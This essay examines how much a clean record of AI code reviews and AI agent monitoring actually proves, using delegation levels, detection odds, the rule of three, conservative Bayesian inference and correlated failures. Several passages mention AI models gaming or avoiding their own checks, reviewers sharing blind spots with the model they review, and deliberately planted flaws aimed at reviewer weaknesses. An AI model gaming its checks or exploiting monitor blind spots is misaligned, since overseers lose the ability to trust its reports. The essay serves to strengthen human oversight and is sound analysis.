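# How far a clean track record justifies trusting an AI reviewer

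## What a track record of AI reviews contains

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to software before it takes effect. On most software teams the change arrives as a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits to shared code with a short description. The edits stay separate from the main version until somebody approves and merges them. The reviewer looks for bugs, security holes and misunderstandings of the task, leaves comments, and approves or blocks the change. An AI reviewer is an AI system in that role. Some AI reviewers read code. Others monitor AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself) and decide whether an action may go ahead.

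Some organisations now let AI reviewers approve work that no person checks. They usually justify this by the system's clean record, meaning that it has reviewed many changes and no serious failure has come to light. How far that record justifies trust depends on what it contains, and a count of approvals leaves most of that out.

### Who writes the code and who checks it

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, its developer, as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September the share had passed 90%, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In April, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*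 (2026) points out. The closest figure is a median of around 50%, which DX, a seller of productivity measurement, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* using data from the companies it tracks.

The number of code changes has grown faster than any team of human reviewers could. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, verification, code review and security have replaced typing code as the slow parts of the job on the team that builds Anthropic's coding tool.

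Companies also use AI to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that an AI reviewer reads every pull request at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge.

Open-source projects have patchier review records. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers some 33,600 AI-written pull requests in popular projects and finds no recorded review for 61% of them. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace, so at most 61% went unreviewed. Where there was discussion, AI agents wrote 72% of the comments. Research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that people who take part are often steering the agent towards what they want rather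 than independently checking its code. The studies gathered in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked for something in the code that would explain why some AI-written changes merge without comment and found nothing, so a lack of comments is not a sign of quality.

### Three degrees of delegation

"AI review" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in how much rests on the AI.

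An AI reviewer has the least authority when it only comments and a person decides. OpenAI's reviewer works this way, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes using the same arrangement as a trial period. New AI reviewers there begin in what he calls shadow mode, posting comments for human approval "until trust is earned".

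A further step is to let the AI approve work and have people audit some of it afterwards. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people then review a sample weighted towards the riskier changes.

In the least supervised arrangement, the AI approves work alone, and people check it again only if something breaks. Clinton says that agents at Anthropic do not merge code to production unchecked, but his article describes a case that comes close. The company's security staff used to review the design of each new project before launch. They had Claude rate the risk, gained confidence in its ratings, and then let project teams approve their own launches whenever Claude rated the risk low enough.

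One organisation can run all of these at once. Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that an AI agent in the company's chat system now lands 65% of that team's product pull requests. Willison adds that the team still reviews critical changes manually but relies increasingly on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. A single approval total for such a company would combine approvals of easy and hard work, some audited and some not.

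### Three quantities behind a clean record

A miss is a harmful defect that the reviewer let through. Misses enter the record only when somebody notices them. Whether a record is clean therefore depends on the number of reviews, the base rate (the share of submitted work that contains a harmful defect before review), the share of those defects that the reviewer misses, and the chance that a miss surfaces within the period the record covers, through a crash, a complaint, an attack or a second reader. The product of these four numbers is the expected number of known misses.

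Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a serious defect, and catches 15 of the defects but misses five. If each miss independently has a 20% chance of surfacing within the period, one will surface on average. But the probability that all five stay hidden is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the reviewer would have a clean record about a third of the time despite missing five serious defects.

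Other inputs give other odds, and the differences can have little to do with the reviewer's skill:

| Serious defects in 1,000 changes | Caught | Missed | Chance that each miss surfaces | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 33% |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% | 80% |

The reviewer in the third row caught 19 of 20 defects. The reviewer in the bottom row caught none and could have approved every change without reading it. Its record looks good because the work it received had almost no defects. Someone who sees only the two clean records cannot tell these reviewers apart.

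The same ambiguity affects records that are not clean. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 while AI came to write more than 80% of new code. Incidents grew about in line with the number of changes, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. It is mildly reassuring that incidents per change did not rise sharply, but that rate shows only the product of the three quantities. Better code with weaker review could produce the same rate, as could worse code whose defects take longer to show.

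When the volume of changes is rising, a track record leans heavily towards recent approvals, whose misses have had the least time to surface. At Anthropic's reported pace, one day in September added twelve times as many changes to the record as one day in May.

The degree of delegation also alters the chance of surfacing, and it does so in an awkward direction. Go back to the reviewer with five misses, and suppose that people who look over an approved change spot half of the defects the AI missed. If they look over every change, each miss stays hidden with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the record comes out clean about 1% of the time. If they look over a random tenth of the changes, the figure is 25%. If they stop looking, it goes back up to 33%. The reviewer is equally bad in all three cases. A record that improves after people withdraw is what one should expect from an unchanged reviewer,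 and a manager who takes the improvement as grounds for withdrawing further has made a mistake. (An audit weighted by risk, like Anthropic's, does better than a random one of the same size, provided the risk ratings are right.)

### What the reviewer finds and what it keeps to itself

Recall is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. A reviewer that finds 15 of 20 defects has a recall of 75%. A false alarm is a report of a defect that is not there, and precision is the share of reports that identify real defects. If the same reviewer filed 25 reports and ten were false alarms, its precision would be 60%. A reviewer that blocked every change would have perfect recall and a clean record, but its users would soon turn it off because it would also block every good change.

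That last danger shaped OpenAI's design. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the reasoning that engineers bypass a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to raise the findings that maximise

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *S* is the damage avoided if it is, *V* is the cost of the engineer's time spent checking, and *F* is the harm a false alarm does. With numbers, a finding that has a 30% chance of being right and would save ten hours is worth three hours on average. If checking it takes one hour and a false alarm costs another four in lost patience, the expected cost is 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 hours, and the reviewer should keep quiet.

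This is sensible for a tool that comments, but it means the reviewer may stay silent either because it found nothing or because its suspicion was too weak to be worth an engineer's time. That difference matters a great deal once silence counts as approval. A track record from commenting is therefore weaker evidence about approving than it looks, even for the same model on the same code. The OpenAI team makes a related point about training, where automated checks should catch as much as possible and can tolerate false alarms. It warns that one verifier used for both training and review may fail at both.

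Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because somebody can check each report. Engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this is only a rough measure of precision, since they may ignore a real bug or make a harmless edit just to resolve a comment. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it requires knowing about defects that nobody reported. OpenAI's test of recall used only issues that people had already identified, a limit the team acknowledges. Anthropic studied past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Skilled engineers had already missed those bugs, so they are harder to find than average. The sample also leaves out bugs that stayed hidden, because every bug in it had caused an incident.

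### Two kinds of correlation

The calculation with 0.8 to the fifth power assumed that misses surface independently of one another. Events are correlated, rather than independent, when learning about one changes the odds of another. Two correlations affect AI review, and they cause different problems.

A reviewer's errors can be correlated across successive reviews. If it misreads a particular date format, for example, it will pass every change that makes the corresponding error, so five misses may be one mistake made five times. Those misses may also stay hidden together until somebody notices one and searches for the rest. If each of the five had an independent 20% chance of surfacing, the record would come out clean 33% of the time, but if they surface all together or not at all, with the same 20% chance, it comes out clean 80% of the time. This correlation makes a long record less informative,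 because a thousand reviews no longer amount to a thousand independent trials.

The other correlation is between the author and the reviewer of the same piece of work. A reviewer may tend to overlook the same errors that an author tends to make. This lowers the reviewer's recall on that author's work, though the number of separate trials need not change. If a reviewer finds 90% of the defects in code written by people but only 50% of those in code written by its own model, a record gathered mostly on human code would greatly overstate its recall once the model became the main author. At Anthropic, the model's share of merged code rose from low single-digit percentages before February 2025 to over 90% in September 2026.

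A reviewer's errors can recur across reviews without being shared by the person or model under review, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a reviewer may repeatedly get one date format wrong in code by people who handle it correctly. A model may also share its reviewer's errors on many unrelated subjects, with no pattern from one review to the next.

OpenAI's author and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they could share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer recovered known issues more often in human-written code than in code its own model had generated. Authors also acted on 46% of its comments on fully AI-generated pull requests, against 53% for human ones. The team judges the reviewer similarly effective on both. A mild shared blind spot could explain the gaps, but so could a difference in how hard the two kinds of code are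 to review. Anthropic runs several narrowly focused review agents on each change, and Clinton writes, without giving a measurement, that these do not share biases and blind spots. Separate instructions and context probably help, but agents that run on one model can still fail on the same things.

### Why safety reviews are harder to score

When a reviewer misses an ordinary bug, a page stops loading, an alert fires, and an engineer finds the responsible change and reverses it. The miss goes into the record with a date and a cause. In a safety review, the reviewer judges whether an attacker could exploit a design, whether an agent is overstepping its task, or whether someone planted a flaw on purpose. People seldom discover errors in these judgments as quickly.

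Seriously harmful changes are rare, so a track record may not contain any. If one change in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a run of 1,000 reviews has about a 90% chance of containing none. In a run with none, even a reviewer that approves everything would have no serious misses.

The harm also tends to come later, because a security hole does nothing until somebody looks for it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software systems, according to Anthropic. Whatever review the code had received had not eliminated those flaws, and they did not count against earlier reviewers' records before a better searcher found them.

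Harm is also hard to trace back to a review. Suppose Claude rates a project as low-risk, the team launches it, and a breach follows a year later. By then the code has changed many times. Investigators will look for the flaw and the intruder, but they can only guess whether a stricter reading of the original design would have prevented the breach. Anthropic logs the reasoning behind each automated approval, so investigators can at least read why the project was approved.

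Deliberate defects are even worse, and Trębacz and colleagues name them among the reasons for automated review. An author who wants a flaw to pass will put it where the reviewer is weak and discovery is unlikely, which lowers both the reviewer's recall and the chance that a missed flaw surfaces later. The OpenAI team watches for signs that its model has learned to game or avoid its own checks, but has no clean direct measure of this. It relies on proxies, mainly how often the reviewer raises actionable issues in AI-written code compared with human-written code.

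## What a run without failures proves if failures are independent

We read a clean record most favourably when we assume that errors don't cluster and that each review is an independent trial with the same small chance of failure. Calculations based on this assumption show roughly the most that a clean record can prove by itself.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a single review ends in a failure, meaning a miss that later comes to light. If reviews are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row produce no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A reviewer that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 reviews without a failure, so 500 clean reviews are good evidence against a failure rate that high. A reviewer that fails 0.1% of the time has a 61% chance of doing the same, so the record is hardly any evidence against that rate.

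The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have just a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 500 reviews this gives 0.597%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They give the rule for *n* above 30. It is already close at *n* = 30, where it gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

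| Clean reviews | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in the next 100,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 2,950 |
| 500 | 0.60% | about 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

If a team hands approval to an AI reviewer after 500 reviews without a failure, it cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, about 600 failures in the next 100,000 reviews. At the pace Anthropic reported for September, 100,000 changes merge in a little over three days.

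To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the reviewer needs 29,956 clean reviews. For 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) puts the requirement for a 1 in 10,000 failure rate between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. Its example is the safety protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

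"95% confidence" means that a reviewer whose failure rate was above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. The difference matters when somebody has picked the reviewer because of its record. If a company tried out 100 reviewers that all fail 0.6% of the time, about five would get through 500 reviews without a failure, and the company would be tempted to keep those five.

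The bound also covers only failures that are discovered. If each miss has a 20% chance of being discovered, the bound on all misses is five times as high, so 500 clean reviews are consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%.

A low failure rate per review also does not imply good recall. Suppose auditors go through all 500 changes and find that five contained a harmful defect and that the reviewer caught all five. Only those five reviews count as trials for recall. The upper bound on the share of defects missed is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, so the record is still compatible with a reviewer that misses nearly half of all harmful defects. The reviewer would have to catch 299 in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. With one harmful defect in every 100 changes, that takes about 30,000 reviews.

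Even with a bound on single attempts, the risk from repeated attempts depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous task with four steps that an AI agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the record supports the same bound for only 10 attempts. An attack on a codebase that is split across four pull requests resembles the second case, because merged pieces stay merged while the author rewrites whatever the reviewer blocked.

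### Forecasting the next reviews

The upper bound is a pessimistic failure rate that the record does not rule out. Someone deciding whether to withdraw human checks may prefer a forecast, which Bayesian statistics can provide. This requires a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before seeing the record. Multiplying the prior at each rate by the probability of the record at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the updated probabilities.

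The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean reviews the posterior density is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*. Its mean, which is the chance that the very next review fails, is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

and the chance that the next *m* reviews are all clean is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 500 clean reviews, the expected failure rate is 1 in 502, or about 200 failures in the next 100,000 reviews. The chance of another 500 clean reviews is 501/1,001, just over one half, and the chance of 5,000 more is 9%. The chance that a clean record will be followed by another of the same length is always close to one half, however long the record. A team that has gone a year without a failure should therefore give even odds to another at the same volume, if the record is all it knows.

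The uniform prior gives nearly the same upper bound as before. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, cite the Bayesian rule of three as 3/(*n* + 1). But here the 95% is the probability, given the prior, that the rate lies below the bound.

Teams sometimes report the number of clean reviews since the last fix, which makes the reviewer look more reliable than its full record would. Software engineers also tend to restart the count after repairing a fault. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an older result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean. If one trial failed along the way,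 the same confidence requires 9,229 trials in all.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI reviewers existed, because aircraft and nuclear plants came to depend on software that was supposed to almost never fail. Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing alone cannot show that software is this reliable.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would therefore wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for a first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side, and one failure would not be enough for a reliable estimate.

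Testing would still take too long if we repaired faults as they appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six repairs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain late in the process rarely cause failures.

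Another response is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail together about once in ten billion hours. But they might actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for a century would probably see no joint failure, and could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli's point also applies to adding a second AI reviewer. Multiplying the two reviewers' small miss rates assumes that their misses are independent, which the record is too short to establish.

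Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian analysis. They measured the record in hours of running time instead of separate trials, and started from a kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate. In their analysis, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a one-half chance of getting through another *t* hours. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

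They then asked how much prior belief could make up for a shorter test. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the budget allows 1,000 hours of testing, which it completes without failing. Under one prior that would justify accepting the system, the observer believes before testing that it has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises this only to 50%.

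For everyday bugs, an AI reviewer can acceptably fail far more often than once in a billion hours, and a busy company can collect 30,000 reviews quickly. For disasters, the old argument still applies. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its reviewer will let through a ruinous change at most once in ten years. By the rule of three, it needs thirty years without one. Reviewing more changes doesn't shorten the wait, because a company that reviews ten times as many must show a failure rate per review that is ten times lower to meet the same limit. Pooling records from many companies would help, provided they used the same reviewer on similar work.

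Butler and Finelli allowed that a system may be testable after all if it receives inputs rarely but can process each test quickly. They calculated that a program that gets one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to handle it, could go through the necessary tests in 16 days. An AI reviewer has some of this advantage, since a company can replay old changes in parallel. Finding out whether each approval was right takes more work. Butler and Finelli mention this problem in passing, and it has grown in importance since. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is correct. If the oracle for an AI reviewer is another model, or the absence of complaints, running more tests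 does little to remove that doubt.

Standards bodies have dealt awkwardly with the difficulty of demonstrating extreme reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest level but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way. The airliner software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the ground that no method could support one, and relied on good practice instead. They thought this inadequate. In 2011 they also objected to readers who attributed to them a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

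### Conservative Bayesian inference

If the conclusion depends so heavily on prior belief, the assessor should not claim more prior belief than the evidence supports. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible range of failure rates, and few people could defend all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less.

The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. They don't specify how that 90% is spread over rates up to that limit, or how the remaining 10% is spread over higher rates. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method looks for the one that, after *n* clean reviews, gives the lowest probability to the claim the assessor wants to make, for example that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

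The worst prior puts the favourable 90% of the belief at exactly 1 in 100,000, the top of its allowed range, because a clean run supports high rates less than low ones. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where it counts against the claim and a clean run weakens it as slowly as possible. If that 10% sat between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, it would count in favour of the claim, and if it sat far above 1 in 10,000, a clean run would soon rule it out.

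Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed this variant for self-driving cars, for which road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. The theorem appears in general form in Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Write θ for the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and *b* for the larger rate in the claim. After *n* independent trials without failure, the lowest confidence in the claim that is compatible with the stated belief is

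$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and *b* at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence (θ) | After 500 clean reviews | After 10,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | 75.8% | 88.1% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | 90.4% | 95.7% | about 8,300 |

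An assessor who starts at 90% needs 8,300 clean reviews, while the rule of three requires 30,000 (though 95% means something slightly different in each case). An assessor who starts at 50% needs no fewer than the rule of three requires. In every row, 500 clean reviews barely change the assessor's confidence.

If ε equals *b*, the two powers in the formula cancel, and the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however long the clean run. For example, an assessor who is 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and has no more specific prior belief, still has a guarantee of only 90% after a million clean reviews. The record can raise the guaranteed confidence only if the assessor starts with some confidence in a rate lower than the one claimed.

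Salako and Muhammad (2025) study a different quantity, the chance that the next *m* trials will all be clean. This is often closer to what a manager wants to know than the underlying failure rate. Earlier researchers had mostly solved such problems in special cases, using separate methods. Salako and Muhammad give one explicit solution for any number of stated beliefs about ranges of the failure rate, with or without past failures. The worst prior again consists of a few spikes, and a computer can quickly solve the equations that give their positions.

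Salako and Muhammad's numerical comparison shows how much a seemingly harmless prior can affect the amount of evidence required. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to a failure rate below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 clean trials. So anyone who uses the uniform prior for convenience, but could defend only those three probabilities, is asking for about a tenth of the evidence they need.

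The work also covers software that might contain no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident of this and has no other beliefs about the software. After any number of clean trials, the chance that the same number again will be clean is at least 97.4%, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior. But a single failure proves that the software has a fault, and because the assessor has no other beliefs, the guaranteed chance then drops to zero. This result probably doesn't apply to an AI reviewer anyway. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect driving software built on machine learning to be free of faults, and the same goes for a model that reads code.

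Salako and Muhammad caution that the method is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that is worst for "the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000" differs from the one that is worst for "the next 1,000 reviews will be clean", so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation.

### Where the prior comes from

A sceptic will object that the 90% is arbitrary. Two assessors who start from different beliefs can reach different verdicts from the same record, and a developer that wants its reviewer approved has an incentive to start with high confidence in it.

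The choice of prior can greatly change the bound. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to express ignorance, and across the family that Winkler and colleagues examined, the bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. When they instead used a prior based on what doctors knew about the old agent, which caused a reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, the bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

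They conclude that no choice of prior is neutral when there are no failures to learn from. Even the uniform prior puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a medical agent or a code reviewer that has passed basic tests. An assessor who declines to state a prior belief therefore either adopts an implausible one by default or uses the rule of three and accepts that the record proves little about rare failures.

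Winkler and colleagues would also reject the worst-case approach, arguing that a pessimistic estimate of one number can make another too optimistic. In their example, the newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was about 2% using the pessimistic rule-of-three figure for the false-alarm rate, and about 5% using their best estimate, so the cautious figure made the family's risk look smaller. Similarly, if an AI monitor allows 13,000 agent actions and then blocks one, an operator who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will take the alarm too lightly. Their objection seems right for interpreting alarms, but conservative inference is better suited to deciding whether to stop checking approvals, because assuming a higher failure rate always favours keeping the checks.

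The main reply to the sceptic is that anyone who claims failures are very rare is already relying on evidence beyond the record, because the 1993 papers showed that the record alone can't support such a claim. Stating the belief as "90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000" at least lets other people ask what it is based on. It might be based on the system's design, tests with known answers, mathematical proofs about parts of the system, or the history of similar products.

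Littlewood and Strigini found each of these sources weaker than engineers tend to assume. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the world. A developer's history helps only a little. If its last ten products all met the target, and one starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. That would be a useful θ, but confirming that the earlier products met a target of 1 failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials for each. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the improvement dramatic.

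Past track records are especially hard to use for AI reviewers because developers replace the underlying models so often. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Under that rule, a new model resets *n* to zero, and the old model's record can only help justify the prior. How much that record should count depends on how similar the two models are in the respects that matter for review. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineering has no convincing measure of similarity between products.

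Machine learning makes the trade-off worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the work on self-driving cars, observes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance before a system runs, so the operating record matters more. Yet conservative inference gives a short record much weight only when the assessor already has other strong evidence. A company that knows little about why its reviewer works therefore needs a record close to the full rule-of-three length, or longer, and has to start again with each new model.

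## How correlated failures weaken the same record

The rule of three treats each review as an independent trial. This overstates the evidence for an AI reviewer, because its reviews tend to go well or badly in groups. Misses can cluster by type of defect, as with the date format in the earlier example that the reviewer always misreads. They can also cluster by repository, if the reviewer misunderstands how one codebase handles logins. A prompt that tells the reviewer to skip configuration files leaves all of them unchecked, and all reviews by the same model version share any gaps left by its training.

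Salako and Zhao collect similar reasons for correlated failures in older software. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a program that has received one of them is likely to receive another soon. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make further failures more likely. An AI monitor could fail in a similar way if it misjudges, early in a long task, what an agent is trying to do, and then interprets every later action based on that misjudgment.

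### Effective sample size

Suppose the record consists of *n* reviews in clusters of *m*, and write ρ for the correlation between two reviews in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, their outcomes are unrelated. If it is 1, all the reviews in a cluster succeed or fail together. The effective sample size, the number of independent reviews that would carry as much information, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

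If 10,000 clean reviews come in clusters of 50 and failures within a cluster have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The record then counts as only 10,000 / 10.8, or about 926, independent reviews, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.32%.

| Correlation within clusters of 50 | Effective size of 10,000 clean reviews | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in the next 100,000 reviews |
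|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30 |
| 0.01 | 6,711 | 0.04% | about 45 |
| 0.05 | 2,899 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 926 | 0.32% | about 320 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 0.76% | about 760 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.49% | about 1,490 |

The formula comes from survey statistics. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a thousand people from twenty villages provide less information than a thousand from all over the country. For a clean record with many clusters, the formula gives roughly the worst case. The figure of 926 is right if a cluster that goes wrong produces a burst of about 11 failures, because there are then about a tenth as many separate chances for failures to start. The same correlation of 0.2 could also arise if, in a fifth of the clusters, the reviews within each cluster all succeeded or all failed, while reviews in the other clusters were independent. The record would then be equivalent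 to about 8,000 independent reviews, and the bound would be 0.037%. An assessor who knows only ρ should therefore treat the formula's result as a cautious figure.

Large clusters weaken the record most. If one model version did all the reviews, the whole record is one cluster, and the effective number of reviews levels off at 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.001 between any two reviews, a million clean reviews would count for no more than 1,000 independent ones.

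All this assumes that somebody knows ρ. To estimate it, one has to see whether failures bunch together, and a clean record has no failures to look at. Salako and Zhao's papers make it possible to say exactly how bad this is. They use a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973, which has two parameters: the overall failure rate *x*, and the probability λ that one failure is followed immediately by another. Failures are independent if λ equals *x* and come in bursts if λ is larger. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

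$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When *x* is small, this is close to e to the power −*nx*(1 − λ), so *x* and λ affect it almost entirely through the product *x*(1 − λ). That product is roughly the rate at which new bursts begin, and the average burst lasts 1/(1 − λ) trials. A reviewer that fails once in 10,000 reviews, independently, has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 reviews without a failure. A reviewer that fails once in 100 reviews, in bursts that average 100 failures, has a 36% chance. The second reviewer makes a hundred times as many errors, but if both had clean records, nobody could tell from those records which reviewer was which.

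A team therefore has to estimate the correlation from other evidence. It can check whether minor misses, which are more common, cluster by repository or by type of defect. It can also study how an earlier model version failed, or test the reviewer on known defects. These methods work only if serious misses cluster in the same way as the observed ones.

### Doubts about independence

Salako and Zhao worked out what an assessor can conservatively claim when they think ρ is probably zero but aren't certain. They extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for the assessor's doubt about independence. In their main example, three assessors begin between 60% and 83% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Each gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, meaning failures cluster, and another 5% to negative correlation, meaning failures spread out more evenly than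 they would by chance.

Doubt about independence hardly matters at first. As clean tests accumulate, confidence calculated under the assumption of independence rises towards certainty, while the conservative figure rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall always happens if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation and has a continuous prior for the failure rate, with no probability set aside for perfect software. Doubt about negative correlation has almost no effect, because a system whose failures were evenly spread would have failed by now.

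Their companion paper has a version that needs only a few stated beliefs. As before, θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and *b* is the larger rate in the claim. Write φ for the probability of positive correlation. If we leave out negative correlation, and φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the lowest confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n+\varphi(1-b)}$$

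When φ = 0, this is the formula for independent trials. The last term in the denominator is new and doesn't contain *n*. The table uses θ = 90%, ε = 1 in 100,000 and *b* = 1 in 10,000.

| Clean reviews | Confidence with no doubt about independence | With 1% on positive correlation | With 5% on positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
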